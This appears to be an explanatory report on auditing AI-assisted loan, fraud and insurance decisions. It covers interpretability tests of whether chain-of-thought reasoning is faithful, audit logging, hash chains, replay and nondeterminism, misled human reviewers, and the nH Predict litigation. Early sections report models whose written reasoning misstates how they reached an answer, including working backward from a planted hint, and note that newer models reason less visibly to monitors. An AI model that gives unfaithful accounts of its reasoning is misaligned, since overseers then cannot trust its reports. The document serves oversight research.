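A *feature dictionary* breaks the activations into separate items, as the sparse autoencoder did for chest X-rays. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses such a dictionary to test written reasoning. It identifies the items that are active both when the model writes its chain of thought and when it answers, subtracts them from the activations, r, to get r′, and measures the change in the probability of the original answer, ŷ:

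Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′)

Suppose the shared items represent heavy debt, and removing them lowers the chance of refusal from 90 to 55 percent. That suggests debt helped cause the refusal. But any damage to the activations might have the same effect, so the test also removes other active items, including sets of the same size. If removing those lowers the chance only to 88 percent, the evidence that debt contributed is much stronger.

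*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* uses a stricter test, which changes the model's internal state in a way that should lead to one particular new answer. For example, a tester could replace the internal state behind "debts are 38 percent of income" with one recorded when the figure was 60 percent. If the decision then changes from approval to refusal, as predicted, the model was using the debt figure as its written reasoning described. A drop in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because a damaged model also makes more mistakes.

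An *attribution graph* traces how dictionary items affect one another and the output for a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe two findings by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60, but its written explanation gave the schoolbook method of carrying digits. In the second, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written reasoning derived 4, but the graph showed that the model had worked backward from the hint to choose an intermediate value that would fit.

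Those examples are convincing, but researchers chose them partly because the method worked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Anthropic added that interpreting one graph could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Pruitt's file would contain thousands of words. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the graphs explain, because it is a share of prompts. No one can yet say what percentage of a model's behavior in a loan decision internal methods account for.

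Newer methods translate activations into words. The *Jacobian lens* estimates how small changes at an intermediate layer would affect what the model later writes, and uses this to list the concepts present at that layer. It averages over many positions in many texts, and some positions add so much noise that the result is misleading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat it as preliminary. Anthropic has also trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language, a method it calls Activation Oracles. An investigator could ask such a model whether its activations represented the applicant's religion when it wrote "refuse". The reply would be generated text, so it would need the same testing as a chain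 of thought.

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms but now favors work that can improve safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating a network's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

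One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the experiments on hints and omitted traits used older models, so their results may overstate how informative current models' written reasoning is.

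### The access a bank or hospital would need

Many banks and hospitals would rent a language model and reach it over the internet, which rules out some of these methods:

| Method | What the bank or hospital needs |
|---|---|
| Planting hints, changing traits, removing evidence | Permission to run many altered files, and the reasoning text for each |
| Measuring sufficiency | The reasoning text and a second language model |
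| Altering a written step | A way to make the model continue from edited text |
| Probes, dictionaries, attribution graphs, lenses | The model's weights, or a provider that shares activations |

The methods in the first row are the most practical. A lender could run two versions of a thousand past applications, changing only the sentence about religion, and learn more about that sentence's effect than by reading a thousand chains of thought. For one disputed refusal, it would have to run both versions of the file many times, because a single changed decision could be due to chance. It would also need the full reasoning text. Some providers return only a summary or the final answer, and Young's figures suggest how much that could leave out.

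To use the methods in the last row, a bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released their code, ready-made lenses and a demonstration on one such model, Qwen3.6-27B. The bank would still need specialists to interpret the readings and would have to test those readings on its own loan files. It would also have to repeat much of the work whenever it changed models, because a probe or lens fitted to one network's activations does not generally work on another's.

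A bank that prefers a more capable closed model depends on the provider to examine the model's activations. It could ask for a contract requiring the provider to do this for disputed decisions and report what it finds. The provider would then be investigating its own product, and the bank could not repeat the examination. The bank could still test the finding by changing the model's input. If the provider reported that religion played no part in a refusal, the bank could remove the sentence about religion from the file and see whether the model still refused.

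## Logging a decision and replaying it later

To test whether one sentence affected a disputed decision, a bank can remove it and rerun the case, but only if it still has the original file, the prompt, the settings and the same version of the model. Engineers keep ordinary software logs to diagnose crashes, so those logs may contain none of these things. The bank therefore has to decide what to record before it knows what people will ask about a decision.

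### One suspicious payment

Suppose Joan Pruitt sends $2,400 to a roofer she has never paid before, and her bank's software flags the payment as possible fraud. An AI agent reviews the payment and retrieves a rule from the bank's fraud guide, under which staff must hold payments of more than $2,000 to accounts less than 30 days old. It looks up the roofer's account, which is 12 days old, and gets a score of 0.71 from a separate fraud model. It recommends a hold and passes the case to an analyst, who agrees. The account was new only because the roofer had changed banks, and Pruitt complains.

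| Step | What to record | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert arrives | The payment details as the agent received them | Did the agent have the right amount and payee? |
| The agent retrieves the rule | The text, its version and the search that found it | Did the agent apply the rule in force that day? |
| The agent calls a language model | The model version, full prompt and settings | Can the bank run the same review again? |
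| The agent looks up the account | The account number sent, the result, and any errors or retries | Did it check the roofer's account or someone else's? |
| The fraud model returns a score | Its version, the features and the score | Did 0.71 come from a version with a known fault? |
| The agent recommends a hold | The original text and the decision that software extracted from it | Did the model recommend a hold, or did the software misread its answer? |
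| The analyst decides | Who opened the case, what the screen showed, and when they acted | Did a person see the account's age before agreeing? |

The bank may have changed the rule from 30 days to 10 since the decision. An investigator who read today's guide would then conclude that the agent had broken the rule, although it followed the version in force at the time. Logging only a link to the guide does not prevent this mistake, because the page can change.

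Raffi Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends logging each tool's inputs, results and errors, and recording each retry separately so that a later success doesn't hide an earlier failure. A log should also distinguish a missing record from an empty one, because an empty list of tool calls could otherwise mean either that the agent used no tools or that the recorder failed.

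### Approvals alongside technical events

The record of Pruitt's payment does not show who allowed the agent to review payments. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose keeping such approvals in the same log as the technical events. Their *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of both, built so that an auditor can detect later changes to it.

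The design has three layers. In the first, small pieces of software called *emitters* attach to tools an organization already uses and record relevant events. Training software records the start of a training run and the test results. The release system records when a version goes live and when its prompt or settings change. The service that runs the model records requests, responses, triggered safeguards and incidents.

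People add entries too. An *approval* authorizes something, such as a new model version. A *risk waiver* allows an exception to a normal control, within stated limits. An *attestation* is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, their reasons, the systems covered and any supporting documents.

The second layer is an *append-only store*, which accepts new entries but is designed to prevent anyone from editing or removing old ones. Every entry includes the time, the person or system that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The third layer lets auditors search the entries, check that nobody has altered them and export the relevant ones.

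For Pruitt's complaint, an auditor could retrieve every entry for the payment agent and read them in order:

- On March 3, the team tested version 7.
- On March 10, the head of fraud operations approved it for payments under $5,000.
- On March 12, version 7 went live.
- On April 2, an engineer changed its prompt.
- On April 9, it reviewed Pruitt's payment.

Nobody approved the new prompt, but the payment record alone would not have shown this, since every step on April 9 ran as intended. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk systems could require approval before any deployment. In this case the rule would also have to cover changes to prompts, because version 7 had been approved.

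The design must also work across companies, because a bank that rents a model cannot see the provider's logs. The provider could publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. The bank's auditor could then confirm that the entry exists and matches the reference without reading the provider's confidential records.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of the design, which shows that it fits into common tools with little extra code. They have not tested whether it helps anyone investigate a real complaint, and they call for studies of how auditors and regulators use such logs.

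### What a hash chain can detect

The store in this design detects changes with a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string called a *hash*. The same data always give the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

A toy version of this starts with a hash of 5. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's value and keeps the last two digits. The entries are a fraud score of 71, a recommendation to hold (code 1) and the analyst's staff number, 44.

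| Entry | Original hash | Hash if the score were 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score, 71 | 06 | 66 |
| Recommendation, 1 | 43 | 63 |
| Analyst, 44 | 45 | 85 |

If someone changes the score to 31 and leaves the hashes alone, an auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 66 instead of 06. Replacing that hash breaks its link to the second, so the person would have to replace every later hash in the log too. The toy function is easy to cheat because many different entries give the same two digits. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

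A person who controls the whole log can still change the score and recalculate every hash, producing a valid chain that ends in 85. They could also delete the analyst's entry, because a chain that stops at 43 is valid too. Ojewale and colleagues write that a check can confirm that nobody has altered or cut short the log, and they suggest depositing hashes with an external timestamping service. With a plain chain, the check can confirm this only if someone outside the bank holds a copy of the latest hash. An outsider who had received 45 would notice either change.

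A hash chain cannot detect an event that nobody recorded. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran two small models on simple accounting checks 48 times, then deleted tool calls from copies of the records. The same calls were missing from every repeat, so the repeats still agreed perfectly, and the shortened records were still in the correct format. A check for required tools caught only half of the faulty records, because only half of the tasks required tools. Comparing the records with a second list, written by the software that ran the tools, caught all 48. A bank could similarly compare the agent's log with the account database's own record of lookups.

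A hash chain protects log entries from later changes, even if they were false when recorded. Khatchadourian reports two problems in the logs for the experiments in *Replayable Financial Agents* that hashing would not have prevented. The logs recorded the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as zero for every Claude model, but the software had never sent that setting to Anthropic. When the software could not find a decision in a model's answer, it recorded a default such as "investigate", and the log did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions.

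### Common formats and an unfinished standard

Pruitt's payment passed through an agent, a database and a fraud model, which may come from three suppliers, each with its own kind of log. OpenTelemetry, an open project, defines a common format for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI represent each agent run, model call or tool call as a *span*, one timed step of a trace.

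The spans are useful only if someone can join them. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following one request means combining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a shared trace identifier from agent to agent would make those logs straightforward to combine.

A common format also does not make a log complete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that two tools may both record a model call when neither can reconstruct how it changed the state of the work. It recommends adding fields where replay needs them, such as the version of the saved state and a hash of any large file stored elsewhere. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) still calls for a common way to connect prompts, retrieved text, tool calls, policy checks and delegated tasks into one decision path.

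The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. Members voted on a draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 18, 2025 and February 10, 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the text had reached its final draft but was not yet a finished standard. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists a publication date of June 14, 2027 for the European edition.

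A companion European standard is meant to help companies meet the logging requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), relies on the ISO/IEC text. It covers how to choose which events to log, including events that could help explain a hazard and events that suggest someone has substantially modified the system. It also sets requirements for storage, retention and privacy. Either draft could still change, so a bank that builds its logs around them may have to revise the logs.

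### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

*Replay* means running a past decision again from saved inputs, versions and settings. A small scoring model will normally return 0.71 again for the same features, but a language model may recommend a hold on Monday and a release on Tuesday for the same case, even if the bank has saved everything listed in the table.

The simplest cause is *sampling*. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, z. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random:

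pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*. If "hold" scores 2.0, "release" scores 1.8 and no other word has a realistic chance, the model writes "hold" 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73 percent at 0.2. At zero, the software skips the formula and always picks the word with the highest score, a method called *greedy decoding*.

Greedy decoding would give the same answer every time if the scores never changed, but rounding can change them slightly. Computers keep only a limited number of digits. With about 16 digits, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding when it is added to −10²⁰. Language models often keep only two or three digits, and they add up a great many numbers. If "hold" and "release" are almost tied, adding the same numbers in a different order can change which one scores higher. The rest of the model's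 output may then differ too.

A server processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its sums. The answer about Pruitt's payment can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. Horace He and others gave this explanation in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Many engineers had thought the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times. The developer Simon Willison quotes the post's conclusion that changing server load is the main reason nearly all such services give varying answers.

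The equipment a model runs on can also change its output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that greedy decoding did not always give the same output across them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver and software library updates as causes.

Finally, a provider can change the model without changing the name customers use for it. A bank should therefore record the exact version where the provider offers one, although the version does not identify the server software, which can also affect the output. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a fault in how its software chose tokens had caused random errors in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes.

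### Measurements on financial tasks

Thinking Machines sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite this result and report their own tests of five models on three financial tasks. They ran each combination 16 times. These are the shares of runs with identical output at a temperature of zero:

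| Model | Questions about company filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work and that larger models are inherently less consistent. The evidence is weak. The five models came from different developers and ran on two different services, so size was not the only difference. Getting identical output in all 16 runs is also compatible with a true consistency rate of about 81 percent. They also report that Thinking Machines achieved exact reproducibility by changing the server software, which suggests that large models are inconsistent at least partly because of how companies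 run them.

The test also counted any change in wording as a failure. For a held payment, a change in the decision matters more, and so may a change in the checks behind it. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian gave two recent models 50 artificial compliance alerts and 50 artificial data errors, and ran each case three times. The score for each case is the share of runs that match the most common result:

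| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results of tools | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33.3 percent, because each run matches itself even if all three paths differ. Scores of 45 to 52 percent therefore mean the models rarely repeated their work exactly. The requests used the providers' default sampling settings, so ordinary sampling may account for much of the variation.

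Some of the variation is harmless. Two independent lookups give the same information in either order, and the strictest comparison also counted differences in the wording of a note to a colleague. But in one data-error case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools and escalated the case to a person in all three runs, even though its searches for earlier fixes returned different evidence. The search found nothing in one run, while a differently worded search in the other two found a record of 50 similar cases that staff had resolved by escalating. A reviewer who saw only the tool names would think the agent had the same evidence each time.

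In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the small model GPT-OSS-20B called the same tools in the same order in every run of three compliance cases but did not always reach the same decision.

The number of runs affects how consistent a system appears. Suppose an agent makes its usual decision 90 percent of the time and one alternative the rest of the time, and each run is independent. The chance that it makes the same decision every time is 73 percent across three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³) but only 43 percent across eight. A bank that tells Pruitt "we ran it again and got the same result" should therefore say how many times it ran the system.

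### Making a replay more exact

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling and takes no extra computation, but it leaves the rounding problem. Thinking Machines addresses that problem by rewriting the basic calculations so that they group the numbers the same way whatever the batch size. This slows the model. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34 percent.

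Another remedy is to use 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that this helped greatly across different equipment, but the numbers take up twice as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method with lower overhead that makes outputs agree more often when the number format changes, though it does not guarantee identical output. The method adds less than 4 percent to the response time for batches of up to four requests.

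A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the weights, the server software and even the old processors. A bank that rents a model depends on the provider to keep the old version available, so it should ask about this before signing a contract. If the provider retires that version, the bank can't replay decisions made with it, even if the log records which version it used.

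An agent's tools also have to return the same results. If the bank repeats Pruitt's review in September, the roofer's account will no longer be 12 days old, and the agent may release the payment for that reason alone. Khatchadourian distinguishes this kind of live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the agent receives the results saved in April. If the agent makes a lookup it didn't make in April, such as checking a different account, the bank will have no saved result to return, so the replay needs a rule for that case. The safest rule is probably to stop and record where the two runs diverged.

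The bank does not always need an exact replay. If the log is reliable, the saved recommendation shows what the model wrote in April. The bank needs a replay when someone doubts the log or wants to know what would have happened with different inputs. Replays that give different results can also be informative. If 100 controlled replays of Pruitt's review gave 58 holds and 42 releases, the original recommendation was close to a coin toss, and the bank would have a good reason to send such cases to an analyst without a recommendation.

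### Proving which model ran

A provider might promise a bank one model but run a cheaper one when its servers are busy. The bank cannot rely on the provider's log to show which model ran, because the provider wrote the log. Without the model's weights, the bank also cannot check by replaying the decision itself.

The provider can use cryptography to prove which model produced an answer. It first publishes a *commitment* to its model, such as a hash of the weights, so that it can't swap them later without detection. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced this output from this prompt. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows this without revealing the weights.

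Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider states that A × B = C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, a checker can choose a column of random numbers, r, and test whether

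A(Br) = Cr

This takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong and the checker draws r from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Some proof systems extend this idea to every layer of a network while hiding the numbers in A and B.

The provider does most of the extra work. Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so proofs are much more practical for a small fraud model than for every call to a large language model. Proof systems also generally use whole numbers instead of ordinary rounded decimals, so the provider has to run a version of the model adapted to that arithmetic. Otherwise, the proof will cover a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer.

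Secure hardware is an alternative that needs less computation. A special processor signs a statement that identifies the software and model it has loaded. The bank has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

Neither method covers the rest of the decision path. A valid proof could show that the right fraud model returned 0.71 for the features it received, but not that those features described Pruitt's payment or that the agent then used that result.

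### Why the agent recommended a hold

Even a complete log and an exact replay would not show whether the account's age or the fraud score led the agent to recommend a hold. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

Replay lets an investigator change one input at a time. A lender could do this by removing the sentence about religion from a loan file. In this case, the investigator might change the account's age to 400 days and see whether the agent releases the payment. These runs show how the recommendation depends on the inputs, but not what happened inside the model.

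*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved states and lists of events are generally not enough to reconstruct an agent's reasoning, and proposes also recording the reasoning in a structured, searchable form. Investigators could then more easily find every case in which an agent cited the 30-day rule. But if the entries come from the model's own account of its reasoning, they may omit what actually decided the case.

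### Privacy, storage and deletion

A log that is good enough for replay contains a lot of personal information. The log in Pruitt's case includes her recent payments, the roofer's account details and a minute-by-minute record of what the analyst did. The roofer may not be a customer of the bank and may never learn that the record exists.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the main log contain mostly hashes and redacted summaries, with references to fuller records that fewer people can open. The log should also record who looks at those records. They warn organizations not to use audit trails as an excuse to monitor users or staff.

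Hashes cannot replace the full records, however. If the bank keeps only the hash of Pruitt's prompt, it can check whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but it cannot recover the prompt or run it again.

Storing the text takes fairly little space. If each review leaves 200 kilobytes of prompts, retrieved documents and results, a million reviews a year take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Saving the model's internal activity would take far more. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a model with 80 layers, each producing 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, a single review would take up nearly 13 gigabytes. A bank would do better to keep what it needs to rerun the model and to record the internal activity only when someone disputes a case.

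A bank could also save space by keeping full records only for held payments, but this would limit later audits. An auditor who suspects that the agent treats some customers unfairly has to compare held payments with similar ones that it released. Keeping full records for a random sample of released payments would preserve some of that evidence.

The law may require a bank to erase personal data it no longer needs, but erasing an entry from an audit trail's hash chain makes the chain fail its check. The usual solution is to store the personal data separately and put only a hash of it in the chain, so the bank can delete the data without breaking the chain.

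A hash can reveal information if there are few possible inputs. There are only a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number, called a *salt*, to the data before calculating the hash, and the bank deletes the salt along with the data. Alternatively, the bank can encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the records must be deleted. Destroying the key also makes backup copies unreadable, as long as no copy of the key survives.

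After either kind of deletion, the bank can still show that it reviewed a payment on April 9 and that nobody has altered the remaining entries. It can no longer replay the review or check whether the agent looked up the right account. If the law lets the bank choose when to delete, the bank should consider how long such errors take to discover. Pruitt noticed her held payment within days, but a pattern of unfair holds across thousands of customers might take years to find.

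## What the human reviewer adds to the record, and what goes missing

When Joan Pruitt's loan application reached an underwriter, the lender's log gained one line with a staff number, the word "confirmed" and the time, 14:30. That line would be the same whether the underwriter read the whole credit report and weighed the missed payment against her steady income, or just glanced at the recommendation and confirmed it.

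An investigator can rerun a scoring model on its saved inputs but cannot repeat the underwriter's review. The underwriter has already seen the model's recommendation, and a colleague reading the file for the first time might have judged it differently anyway. Most of what the lender did not record about the review at the time is therefore lost. The underwriter's signature can also mislead, because the log then names a person as the decision-maker even if that person contributed nothing. This can matter legally, since European rules on automated decisions may not apply when a person is meaningfully involved.

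### What a record of review should contain

| What to record | What it lets an investigator check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own judgment before the recommendation appears | Whether the recommendation changed their mind | Whether the change was for the better |
| The screen shown and the documents opened | Whether they could have noticed a given error | Whether they read what they opened |
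| The time spent on the case | Whether there was time to read the file | Whether they spent that time reading |
| The final decision, with a reason for agreeing or overriding | What they say they relied on | Whether that reason came first or was found afterward |
| The targets and rules the reviewer worked under | Whether they were free to disagree | Pressure that nobody wrote down |

The first row is the most informative and probably the rarest. Suppose the system recommends refusing 1,000 applications and underwriters refuse 970 of them. If they would have refused 960 without the recommendations, the system hardly affected them. If they would have refused only 700, it changed their decision in at least 270 cases. The final decisions look the same either way. Those 270 refusals are not necessarily mistakes, because the recommendations may have reflected something the underwriters missed.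 The lender could check by giving a sample of them to a senior underwriter who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision.

Asking underwriters for their judgment first takes time, so a lender might do it only for a random tenth of files. The lender should also ask for reasons when underwriters agree, not only when they override. Otherwise, the process encourages tired underwriters to agree with one click rather than write a paragraph explaining why they disagree.

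A lender can also plant test cases with recommendations it knows are wrong. If underwriters catch 20 of 50, the lender has an estimate of how much protection the review provides, which signatures alone could not give it.

### Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and others published an experiment of this kind in *JAMA*. They had 457 hospital clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia, lowered it by 11.3 points.

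Some clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The maps should have helped them spot the biased model, which often relied on irrelevant areas. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the maps. That was about 2 points less than the fall without them, a difference that could have been due to chance. Two thirds of the participants had not known that such models could be biased.

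Training may not prevent reviewers from being misled by faulty AI advice. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and others tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice on each. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors whose advice was sound. The study was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient in person.

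The closest evidence on lending comes from a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system about as often as one designed to be fair. Loan officers would struggle to notice such discrimination because they see one applicant at a time. A diligent officer could check every figure in Pruitt's file and still not know that the system treats her neighborhood worse than others.

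It is less clear whether reviewers do better if they commit to a judgment first. In a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, Selin Everett and others compared an AI system that gave its opinion before the clinician with one that gave it after. Clinicians were 85 percent accurate when the AI went first and 82 percent accurate when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Those without the system scored 75 percent. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial shows little about how well clinicians resist bad advice. But it suggests that a hospital could record doctors' own judgments first without losing much of the system's benefit.

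Those independent judgments may get worse over time. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it for other procedures. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

### nH Predict: who decided to stop paying

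In the lawsuit over nH Predict, patients and the insurer UnitedHealth disagree about whether doctors made the decisions attributed to them. The patients had UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans, and needed care in nursing facilities after leaving the hospital. A company called naviHealth began managing such care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company the following year.

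According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. Suppose Pruitt's father, Walter, enters a nursing facility after breaking his hip, and the tool predicts a 17-day stay.

On November 14, 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed its medical staff to follow the algorithm in ending payments, according to a summary in KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. STAT's own account of the investigation, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that the company's overall target in 2023 was to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that employees who did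 not follow the projections risked losing their jobs.

One percent of Walter's 17 days is about four hours. An overall target would not hold each patient to that margin, since one person can stay five days longer than projected if another leaves five days early. It would still put pressure on a coordinator who already had several long stays that month, and that pressure would not appear in Walter's file.

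The patients sued on the day of STAT's report. At the time, Healthcare Dive quoted the company's reply that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth denied the allegations about the 1 percent target and disciplining employees.

*Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026) gives the company's fullest account of the process. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, deal with patients and facilities and may approve care. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is still medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and the company says they do so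 without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge, for example by arranging help at home, and to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies.

That last use matters because a tool can affect a decision even if the person who makes it never sees the output. Suppose the 17-day prediction leads Walter's coordinator to schedule a review on day 15. A physician then reads his chart, applies Medicare's criteria and ends coverage. The record would correctly show an individual decision by a doctor, but it might not show why the review took place on day 15 instead of day 25. More reviews also raise the risk of wrongly ending coverage. If that risk were 5 percent for each review, independent of the others, it would be about 19 percent over four reviews.

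An investigator tracing this influence would need the prediction, the review dates and any changes to them, and a record of whether the physician had the nH Predict report on screen. Company-wide figures cannot replace this information. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that a Senate investigation found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The company replied that the Senate report ignored Medicare criteria calling for greater scrutiny of this care. In *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) acknowledged that insurers denied giving the technology final authority. The doubled denial rate is a good reason to investigate, but it could come from the tool, stricter doctors or a change in the cases those doctors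 received.

### What the court has allowed so far

In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers decide coverage. Ruling on those five would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's denials or its methods were reasonable.

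The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because they depend on UnitedHealth's own documents. Its plan told members that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would decide on their care. A court could judge whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient needed more care.

Medicare patients normally must complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue. Judge Tunheim waived this requirement, partly because the patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that neared the final level. At that stage of the case he had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that any of this happened.

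The two sides then fought over documents. In the same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over, among other things:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment;
- records of how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it;
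- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care;
- the names of the coordinators and medical directors who decided to end coverage for 300 patients.

UnitedHealth did not have to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because Elkins did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. The patients' experts may therefore be unable to test nH Predict's accuracy. The staff records could be more useful anyway for assessing the promise about doctors. If the company rated coordinators on how closely stays matched the projections, that would be evidence that coordinators were not free to disagree with the projections, however accurate they were.

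The names of the staff who handled those 300 patients' cases substitute for a record of what each reviewer thought, because lawyers can ask these people how they reached their decisions. But some of the cases may be more than six years old, and a medical director may have handled thousands since.

The documents took longer than the 21 days Elkins had allowed, and in May she granted UnitedHealth an unopposed extension (2026). On September 1, she let the company amend its answer and gave the patients until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The amendment concerned a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has reviewed. The defense responds to the patients' theory of damages. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for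 their insurance because they were promised a kind of review they did not get.

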